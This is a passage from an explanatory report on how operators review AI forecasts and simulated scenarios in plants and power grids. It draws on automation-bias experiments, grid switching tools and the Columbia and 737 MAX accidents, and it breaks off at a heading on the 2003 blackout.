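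If it does operate in plants, scenario approval could make it worse, because failures are harder to notice. In AutoCAMS, the red light stays on after a wrong repair, so the operator can see that the repair failed. But suppose the software forecasts a jam on the bottling line, the operator approves a slower speed, and no jam occurs. The shift looks like a success whether the forecast was right or the line was never going to jam.

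Other mistakes are easy to miss. An unnecessary slowdown may reduce output by a few percent without anyone asking why, and a jam six hours later may happen on someone else's shift. An operator could therefore approve several bad scenarios without the kind of experience that made the Berlin students more careful. This is one argument for planting scenarios known to be wrong among the real ones.

### When the advice is about the future

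AutoCAMS and scenario approval differ most in the evidence available when the operator decides. In AutoCAMS, the aid diagnosed an existing fault, and the current readings clearly contradicted its diagnosis. The bottling operator has current readings only for the scenario's starting values.

The AutoCAMS results therefore apply best to the parts of a scenario that describe the present, such as the cap batch or the position of a cooling valve. People may do worse than the students at checking the other parts, because less evidence is available. Experienced operators know their plant far better than students know a simulated spacecraft, and they have more to lose from a mistake, but it's hard to say whether this makes up for having less evidence.

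Ohio State University's news release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study whose task was closer to forecasting, by Morey, Rayo and Woods in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each looked at ten patient cases and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care.

Every case included vital signs, laboratory results and background information. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both or neither. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Some of the AI's predictions were deliberately wrong.

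According to Ohio State University, the more accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 percent. These percentages are based on ratings of concern, so they can't be compared with the share of AutoCAMS students who followed a wrong diagnosis. But they show that bad advice can hurt performance more than good advice helps it, even when people have relevant data in front of them.

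The AI's notes had little influence, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "swept everything else away". Control-room software often displays forecasts just as prominently, and operators may react similarly. But the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much professional experience would help.

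### Whether expertise protects reviewers

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias in both novices and experts. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias. The AutoCAMS results fit the point about instructions, since the students who followed wrong diagnoses had all been told to check. However, experiencing a wrong diagnosis did make these errors less common, so the bias can be reduced even if it cannot be prevented.

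A more recent review is more encouraging. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI systems that give reasons for their output. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that tested domain experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also used experts doing work that suited them. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so these counts are approximate.)

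Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. This seems plausible, and is a good reason not to apply figures from studies of online workers directly to an operator who will have to clear any jam that results.

The encouraging results may not apply to scenarios, though. The survey classifies tasks as diagnostic when they concern the present and most of the relevant data is available, and as prognostic when they involve predicting the future from incomplete data. Of the seven studies in which experts showed weak bias or none, the survey classifies six. Five used diagnostic tasks, one used a task about explaining past or present events, and none used prognostic tasks. By contrast, most of the studies that found bias used prognostic tasks. Experts may resist bad forecasts just as well, but these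 studies don't show that they do.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training or experience may have helped them resist bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. In a plant, the same pattern would mean that operators catch more wrong advice but reject correct advice at least as often.

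### The effort of disagreeing

The largest experiment on this subject also had the simplest task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure labelled as the AI's answer. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right figure.

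Workers who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites this as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes effort. These workers did correct fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent, although the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

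Asking scenario reviewers to give a reason for each rejection might reduce careless rejections and save some valuable rare events, but it might also let more wrong scenarios through. Asking for a short reason for each approval as well would make the effort of approving and rejecting more equal, though Beck and colleagues did not test this.

The workers' success depended heavily on the kind of error:

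| Error in the suggested figure | Share of cases in which workers caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Breaks a rule about which figures count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so the workers could have checked all three kinds, but they were much better at comparing two numbers than at applying a rule. A scenario reviewer may likewise notice that a starting speed is wrong but miss that a correct speed is outside the model's validated range. The comparison is limited because an engineer who uses a rule every day should apply it better than someone who has just read it.

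Some obvious remedies did not help. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of workers made no meaningful difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS finding that one early failure made people more careful, but a failure may have more effect when people discover it. The AutoCAMS students saw the red light stay on after a wrong repair, whereas many online workers may not have realised that the first three suggestions were wrong.

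Workers who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Their suspicion helped overall in this experiment because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. In a plant where 20 of 1,000 scenarios are wrong, the same level of suspicion could lead reviewers to reject many more correct scenarios than wrong ones, so this result doesn't justify choosing reviewers for their dislike of AI.

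### Whether explanations help people find errors

Developers often hope that explanations will help people notice when an AI system is wrong, and the best factory experiment supports this. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had nearly 14 years' experience on average. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects.

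All the workers saw an AI quality score for each board and a reference picture of a faultless one. About half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where the AI detected a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
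|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct AI predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong AI predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound items judged correctly and the share of defective items judged correctly. Heatmaps improved it in both experiments without slowing anyone down, but only the factory workers became better at overruling wrong predictions. The radiologists improved overall because they followed more of the correct predictions, and they caught a somewhat smaller share of the AI's errors with the heatmap.

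The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five images in each experiment, missing two problems and raising three false alarms. These catch rates are averages over many people who saw the same five mistakes, so they could be different with another set of mistakes.

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could easily check the heatmap's markings. If it marked a spot on the board, they could compare that spot with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no such picture, and lung lesions can be small and hard to see. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the bottling operator is closer to the radiologists' position, because there is no faultless recording of the coming shift to compare against.

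An explanation can also direct attention to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the first, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. They always saw a simulated AI verdict, and in half of the AI-assisted trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. Overall, the boxes reduced the error rate from 14.3 to 8.7 percent.

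In some trials, the AI was right that a bar was faulty, but the box explaining its verdict marked an intact one. People then missed the real fault more often than when they saw the verdict alone. Eye-tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the tray and looked at the faulty bar less often.

If the software correctly forecasts a jam but wrongly blames the cap feeder, an operator might inspect the feeder, find nothing wrong and reject the forecast.

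Written explanations have a weaker record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, and did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Three participants did not notice the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to the study's initial assumption, participants did not always read the explanations in detail.

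Explanations may make a wrong action more convincing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online workers supervised simulated drones that explained their actions. The workers understood 62.5 percent of the mission's status correctly when the drones acted correctly, but only 23 percent when the drones acted wrongly. Five domain experts also accepted a wrong action and believed a person was in the scene. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, although comparing right and wrong actions does not by itself separate the effect of the explanation from that of the action.

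These studies suggest that an explanation is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check directly. In the acetone plant, the software could show the model's estimate of the current cooling-water valve opening, 68 percent, next to the measured 88 percent. An operator could act on that difference. A paragraph explaining why the column pressure will stay steady would add no new evidence and could make the wrong forecast more persuasive.

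The timing of advice may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared systems that mainly recommend a decision to pilots with systems that support the pilots' own reasoning throughout. Adding continuous support to recommendations reduced overreliance and led to faster decisions. A bottling line could try the same approach by showing the operator how the capping machine is changing during the shift and asking for the operator's own prediction before displaying the forecast.

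## The time, skill and staffing that review needs

Asking the bottling operator for a prediction before showing the forecast takes time, and so does opening the readings behind it or running the simulation again. The plant keeps running meanwhile. Simulation, review and action together must therefore take less time than the process allows:

t<sub>simulate</sub> + t<sub>review</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> < t<sub>available</sub>

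Suppose a machine will trip (shut itself down automatically) in 10 minutes. If the simulation takes 2 minutes, the review 4 and the action 1, the operator has 3 minutes to spare. Running the model again with one input changed would take 2 of those minutes, and reading the new result could easily take the third, so the operator has time for only one such check.

These figures are assumptions, and the real ones may leave less time. Ko and Lin's simulation step took nearly 3 minutes on average. The time to act must also include the plant's response. The acetone plant's control loops needed at least 8 minutes to settle, so a command given there 7 minutes into a 10-minute countdown might come too late to prevent the trip.

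The 10 minutes is itself a forecast. If the trip could come between 7 and 13 minutes from now, the operator should plan for 7, which leaves no slack. When there is too little time for a proper review, it may be better to take a step that needs no simulation, such as slowing the machine to a speed the plant has used many times, and then review the other options.

### Reviews that queue

An operator who can review one scenario in time may not be able to review twelve an hour. At 4 minutes each, twelve reviews take 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for alarms, phone calls and the rest of the job.

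The total also hides the waiting. If requests arrive at random and one person reviews them in turn, doing nothing else, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = u × s / 2(1 − u)

Here s is the length of a review and u is the share of the hour that reviews occupy. With s = 4 minutes and u = 0.8, the average wait is 8 minutes. The machine that will trip in 10 minutes leaves only 3 minutes to spare, so after an average wait the operator would start too late. Halving the requests to six an hour lowers u to 0.4 and the average wait to 1.3 minutes, a sixth of what it was.

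In a real upset, the queue could be longer than the formula predicts, because one fault can set off several requests at once. Two-minute reviews would shorten the average wait to 40 seconds at twelve requests an hour, but they would leave less time to notice a conflict. The AutoCAMS students who caught the wrong diagnosis were those who slowed down over the conflicting readings.

Adding a reviewer is expensive. Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A plant with two requests a shift can't justify that, and will probably give the job to whoever is already in the control room.

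### Plans for tomorrow's power grid

Electricity transmission is a useful case because grid operators already act on forecasts every day. A power line can carry only so much current before it overheats, so operators use forecasts to find lines that will be overloaded, or would be if another line failed. To relieve those lines, they can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive. They can also open and close switches at substations, which costs almost nothing but redirects power across the network in ways that are hard to predict.

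TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has put a tool called GridOptions in one of its control rooms to help with switching. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room. GridOptions works on forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. When the forecast shows an overload, the software searches for combinations of switching actions that would relieve it and offers the operators several plans.

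Operators can compare the plans' advantages and disadvantages in grid security and switching complexity. For example, one plan might relieve more of the overload while another needs fewer actions. The designers chose this format over a single recommendation so that operators would weigh evidence for and against each option instead of just accepting or rejecting one. The operators decide and carry out the switching themselves.

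The version of the tool that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe lacks some useful checks. Operators can't enter a plan of their own and compare it with the software's. The tool doesn't warn them when it recommends an action they haven't seen before, and it still needs a measure of how uncertain its results are. It also runs separately from the other software in the control room, so operators have another screen to consult.

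De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, add that the tool covers only eight substations and is fast enough only for day-ahead use. They say it showed that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. Both papers have authors who work at TenneT. The congestion figure measures the value of the plans, not of the review. Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not report how often operators follow the plans, how long they spend on them or whether they have ever caught a bad one.

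### Thousands of plans a second

Grid planners working from a forecast for the next day still have little time for review, because they have to settle the switching before they can work out which power stations to pay. *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners in Germany take about 45 minutes to find a switching plan by hand, and those in Belgium aim for under 30. Software that proposes plans therefore has to finish within 15 minutes to leave people time to review them.

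Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating the software. Two of the paper's three authors work for Elia Group, which runs grids in both countries. In a test on historical data, loading the grid model took 7 minutes, and start-up and display took another 2. The researchers then allowed 5 minutes for the search and a fuller check of the results. The search ran for 3 minutes and scored 768,064 candidate plans on one grid and 512,128 on the other, or roughly 4,300 and 2,800 a second.

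It is this fast because it uses simplified power-flow equations. The fuller check uses the complete equations and simulates the failure of individual lines and other equipment. On the second grid, only 16.9 percent of the candidates passed. About a quarter failed because the complete equations showed that the plan either did not reduce the overload or increased the number of overloaded lines. The simplified equations had shown an improvement in all of these cases, so a planner who saw only those results would have had little reason to object.

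Even after this check, 133 plans remained on the second grid. At an assumed 4 minutes each, one person would need almost nine hours to review them all. If the software runs for its full 15 minutes, the German planners have about 30 minutes left, enough to review seven plans, and the Belgian planners have time to review three. The software therefore has to select the few plans people see, and they can't tell from those whether it left out a better one.

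Planners have to check short circuits and whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a disturbance, because the software checks neither. They also have to judge which differences between plans matter. On the second grid, the overload was 2,637 megawatts before any switching. The best plan reduced it to 905 megawatts by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations into electrically separate parts. Another plan reduced it to 918 megawatts without splitting any substations. Westerbeck and colleagues point out that the difference of 13 megawatts barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and they expect that operators would prefer the simpler plan.

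On the first grid, no single switching action passed the full check, but some combinations reduced the overload from 1,269 megawatts to 160. Each action in such a combination can make things worse on its own, so a planner who tests a plan one step at a time might reject a sound plan after the first step.

Software can be much faster on smaller problems. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that recommends actions in under a second for a simulated grid of 118 substations. According to the paper, operators have between a few minutes and several hours to deal with an overload, depending on how unexpected it is. An operator with five minutes could examine one recommendation for four minutes and would have to take the others on trust.

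Making the software even faster would hardly help. For the machine that trips in 10 minutes, cutting the simulation from 2 minutes to 1 second would increase the slack from 3 minutes to about 5. That is enough for only one more 4-minute review, however many scenarios the software could produce in that time.

### Four kinds of support in a formaldehyde plant

Better alarms, clearer procedures or advice from an AI system might help people work faster without checking less. A large simulator experiment tested all three in a model of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 participants into four groups of 23:

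| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The AI system detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a short list of steps adapted to the plant's current state. Participants in group 4 could follow this advice, use the ordinary procedures or combine the two.

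Each participant faced three faults, in order of difficulty. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Only a field operator out in the plant could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until then.

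*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports how 87 of the participants performed. In the first two scenarios, group 4, which had the AI advice, reacted faster than group 3, brought the pressure back to normal sooner and had fewer alarms. In the second scenario, the consequences for the plant were also less serious. The share of participants who failed outright did not differ significantly in either scenario, so the advice mainly made people quicker.

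In the hardest scenario, the AI advice had almost no measurable effect. Group 4 acknowledged more alarms than group 3 but did not do significantly better at protecting the reactor. Coloured alarms did help in that scenario, as fewer people failed in group 2 than in group 1, whose alarms were all white.

Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. Groups 2 and 3 differed significantly on 3 of 31 comparisons, and chance alone would typically produce one or two. Groups 3 and 4 differed on 15 of 34, far too many to be explained by chance.

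Participants also rated how much the procedures helped them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell in every group between the first scenario and the third, when people most needed help. It fell furthest in the group with AI advice, from 4.26 to 3.10.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), from the same research project, used questionnaires and other measurements to study 47 participants, with and without AI advice. It reports that the advice reduced perceived workload and increased awareness of the situation. That is encouraging, but lower workload isn't always a good sign in reviewers, who may feel less busy because the advice saves them a search or because they have stopped checking it.

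The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations, because it wasn't designed to test whether people would notice wrong advice. Its results also apply more to beginners than to working operators. The participants' average age was 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering; a few were doctoral candidates or professors. They knew the chemistry but had only 30 to 45 minutes of training on this plant, plus a five-minute video. An experienced operator might gain less from the advice in the easy scenarios and cope better with the alarm flood.

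### Crews whose job is to follow procedures

Even an experienced operator may not see checking a scenario as part of the job during an upset. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a pilot study by Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government research centre. Two nuclear operators, one acting as supervisor, worked through simulated faults in a full-scale replica of a control room. The instruments showed the true state of the plant in some runs, but in others some of them falsely showed normal values.

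The operators noticed that some readings did not respond as they should to their actions, and in one run they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, partly because of automatic safety systems.

Afterwards, the operators explained that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe. They would normally leave diagnosis to a separate team, which would start once the plant was stable. On the first day of the experiment they had tried to work out what was happening, but they later stopped because only following the procedures was closer to what they would do at work.

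The study had one crew of two people, so it was too small to establish how often operators notice false readings. The crew's workload ratings did not differ significantly between true and false readings, but two people could hardly have produced a significant difference. They also did the runs with true readings first, while they were still learning where to find the controls.

The crew's explanation is the most useful result, because it fits how nuclear plants organise the work. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) note in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* that emergency procedures never require operators to know the cause of a problem. Operators match the symptoms to a procedure and follow its steps. This is sensible in an emergency, but judging a simulated scenario requires the kind of diagnosis that the procedures let operators postpone.

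Andersen and colleagues reanalysed recordings of five crews of licensed operators, with three to five members each, in a simulator in Halden, Norway. Each crew faced two emergencies with several faults at once, in which following the procedures was not enough for a safe and effective shutdown. In one of them, the effects of a large leak hid a smaller one, so the crew had to look for information that no procedure told them to collect.

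The researchers found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount evidence against it. Some crews also made errors because they relied on knowledge of their home plant that did not apply to the simulated one. The procedures made these effects stronger. The study included only five crews, so it is better evidence that such errors happen than of how common they are.

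Someone reviewing a scenario could easily make the same mistakes. An operator who has just read that the capping machine will jam may look only for signs of a jam. It would be better to check the reading that would be different if the forecast were wrong. An operator who has moved from another line may reject a sound scenario because the old line behaved differently.

The two studies leave unclear how much a larger crew would help. The Sandia operators found it very difficult to run the plant with two people and said that a typical crew has five. Adams and colleagues suggest that extra operators might have had time to investigate the inconsistent readings. But according to Andersen and colleagues, an earlier analysis of the Halden recordings found that crew size and make-up did not influence performance. Five crews are too few to establish whether crew size matters. An extra person probably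 helps most when given a specific task, such as checking the scenario while the others run the plant.

### Three skills that one person rarely has

Reviewing a scenario takes knowledge of the process, knowledge of the model's limits and some statistical judgement. For the slower bottling shift, these skills answer different questions, and different people are likely to have them:

| Skill | Question about the slower shift | Who is likely to have it |
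|---|---|---|
| Process knowledge | Would this machine run smoothly with today's caps? | Operators, maintenance technicians and process engineers |
| Knowledge of the model's limits | Has anyone compared the model with the line at 90 percent speed? | The engineers who built and validated the twin, who may work for a supplier |
| Statistical judgement | Is the predicted improvement larger than the forecast's usual error? | Data analysts and some engineers |

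On a night shift, the operator may be the only one of these people in the building. This may not be a problem when a jam is forecast six hours ahead, because an engineer on call could answer a question within half an hour, but when a trip is forecast in 10 minutes, the operator has to rely on process knowledge and whatever is on the screen.

Plants can partly make up for gaps in the other two skills by showing operators a list of tested conditions and a range of simulated outcomes. The planner who preferred the simpler switching plan needed to know only that 13 megawatts was close to the usual forecast error. Process knowledge is harder to supply this way, because nobody can list in advance everything an operator might notice.

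Leyli-abadi and colleagues divide the necessary knowledge differently. They list the system and how to control it, what the AI can and cannot do, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and how colleagues' decisions affect each other. The last is easy to forget, but a scenario that is correct for the capping machine can still cause trouble if the operator of the next machine has just approved a different speed.

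### How automation can wear skill away

People learn a process by running it, and automation takes away some of that practice. Suppose a bottling line jams 50 times a year and five operators share the shifts equally, so each clears about ten jams. If predictive software prevents 45 of the 50, each operator will clear about one. The plant is much better off, but an operator hired after the software is installed will have little experience to compare with a simulated jam, even after a few years. The remaining jams are also likely to be the unusual ones that the software failed to predict.

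Reviewing scenarios may not replace the lost practice. Drawing on earlier psychological research, Andersen and colleagues say that people develop expertise only where a situation offers reliable cues and is regular enough for them to learn its patterns. An operator who clears a jam sees at once whether the repair worked, but an operator who approves a slower shift gets no such feedback.

Training on a simulator can restore some of the practice, but it is risky if the model that runs the simulator also generates the scenarios for review. If the model leaves out that caps soften in the heat, operators who train on it will get used to a line where caps never soften, and they may then find the model's mistaken forecasts more plausible than before.

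It is uncertain how quickly control room operators lose skill when they have AI support. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name this loss as a risk but don't measure it. They suggest giving GridOptions users more practice, for example by letting them enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, or by asking them whether a recommendation fits what they know about the grid. Both would use some of the few minutes operators have for review.

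### Controllers that operators switch off

Operators sometimes avoid using automation they don't understand. Many process plants have advanced controllers, which use a model of the plant to adjust several valves at once. Control engineers have long reported that operators switch these controllers off when they can't explain what the controller is doing. Others leave the controller on but set its limits so tightly that it can hardly move a valve. These reports come mostly from individual plants, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

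The formaldehyde experiment gives mixed evidence on this point. The 2024 paper concludes from participants' ratings that people with AI advice still relied on the ordinary procedures, and suggests that they may not have trusted the AI at first. Simulator logs in the 2025 paper show that these participants opened fewer procedures than group 3 in the first scenario, but not significantly fewer in the other two. They may have opened procedures because they distrusted the AI, or because it was sensible to check its advice.

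Grid operators also rarely use switching plans, although these cost far less than paying power stations to change their output. De Jong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding a good plan in time, so the low use is weak evidence of distrust.

An operator can be right to switch off a controller whose next action they can't predict, because they also can't tell when it has gone wrong and will have to take over if it fails. Similarly, a reviewer who understands neither the model nor its limits can only approve or reject scenarios by habit.

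TenneT has started by having GridOptions only suggest plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that it should take on a larger role only after it has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. Until then, operators can learn where its plans tend to go wrong while still making every switching decision themselves.

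## Accidents in which review of a simulation failed

The four accidents described here involved engineering models, not modern AI: a formula for impact damage, a flight simulator, a model of a power grid and a program that predicts how cement flows in an oil well. The people reviewing the simulations knew their subject and had a lot to lose. Most were engineers and managers who had hours or days to decide, so in some ways their job was easier than that of an operator who has a few minutes to decide whether to approve a scenario.

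### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing 82 seconds after lift-off. Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days, which gave engineers time to work out whether the wing could survive the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes their work day by day.

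Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size and speed from film of the launch, and these estimates later proved remarkably accurate. The analysts then turned to Crater, a model that predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-protection tiles:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)<sup>0.45</sup> d ρ<sub>P</sub><sup>0.27</sup> (V − V*)<sup>2/3</sup> / (S<sub>T</sub><sup>1/4</sup> ρ<sub>T</sub><sup>1/6</sup>)

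Here p is the depth of the hole; L, d and ρ<sub>P</sub> are the length, diameter and density of the foam; and V is the component of the foam's velocity perpendicular to the surface. V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S<sub>T</sub> and ρ<sub>T</sub> are the tile's strength and density.

The formula gives a depth for foam of any size, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether real tiles behave that way. If only the size changes, the depth is proportional to L<sup>0.45</sup> × d<sup>0.55</sup>. For a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches wide, as in the Columbia analysis, the calculated hole is about 11 times as deep as for the largest test cylinder, which was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch wide.

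| Input | Crater's tested or applicable range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | About 1,200 |

A reviewer who checked only the speed, density and proportions would have found all three in range. The volume was 400 times too large.

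Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which meant that hot gas might reach the aluminium frame. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative, and because it ignored a dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but the pieces in those tests were 3 cubic inches or less. The board wrote that the model's precision is unknown outside its validated limits, so it could have been wrong in either direction.

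The engineers assessed the wing's carbon-composite leading edge in much the same way, using a similar formula that an earlier team had calibrated in 1984 by firing small pieces of ice at the material. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the possible foam paths hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did another analysis. The board later found that the foam critically damaged the leading edge (finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now).

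The analyst who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and he had doubts about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced Boeing team in California, which had just handed over responsibility for the model.

On 24 January, the analysts presented their results to the manager of the engineering support room. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far beyond its test data, but they concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight. An hour later, the manager summarised their results aloud, without the charts, for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said there was a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but he did not say how far the foam was outside the test data. The Columbia Accident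 Investigation Board notes that nobody asked a technical question and that the official minutes did not mention the foam.

The managers could have asked the military to photograph the wing from the ground or from space. Engineers asked for such pictures three times, but the managers decided not to ask the military. They wanted proof of a "mandatory" need, which the engineers could not give without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof." The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have required evidence that it was safe.

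Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer and one of the most persistent doubters, had requested pictures of the wing. He wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. On 26 January he accepted another Crater-based analysis, of the landing-gear door. He grew more comfortable with the whole assessment after Boeing engineers told him they were confident in it, although he had received no new evidence about the wing.

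Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing the crew. Managers had believed that nobody could do anything about serious damage, but the board described a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS lowered it by moving the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not.

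Boeing put pilots in an engineering flight simulator and moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. Boeing concluded that pilots would readily recognise the problem and follow the standard procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted the assumptions behind that rating.

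The simulator reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights, a false sensor reading also set off alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and a stall warning that shakes the control column.

| What the pilots experienced | Simulator test | Both accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic nose-down movement | Yes | Yes |
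| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Shaking control column | No | Yes |
| Airspeed disagreement alert | No | Yes |
| Altitude disagreement alert | No | Yes |

On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently switched off the stabilizer trim motor, but the aircraft remained out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

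Boeing could have started the test with a false sensor reading instead of moving the stabiliser directly. If the simulator modelled the connected systems, the other alerts would have followed. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," the NTSB's Dana Schulze told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). FAA rules already required that crews be able to understand alerts when several appear at once.

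The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It based this conclusion on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond, so the incomplete test is only part of the explanation. Of the four cases, this test is the clearest example of a simulation that left out an accompanying event, because everything the pilots saw in the simulator was realistic. A plant would make the same mistake if it tested operators on a jammed capping machine with one alarm, when the sensor fault behind a real jam warning would set off six.

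### The North American blackout, 2003

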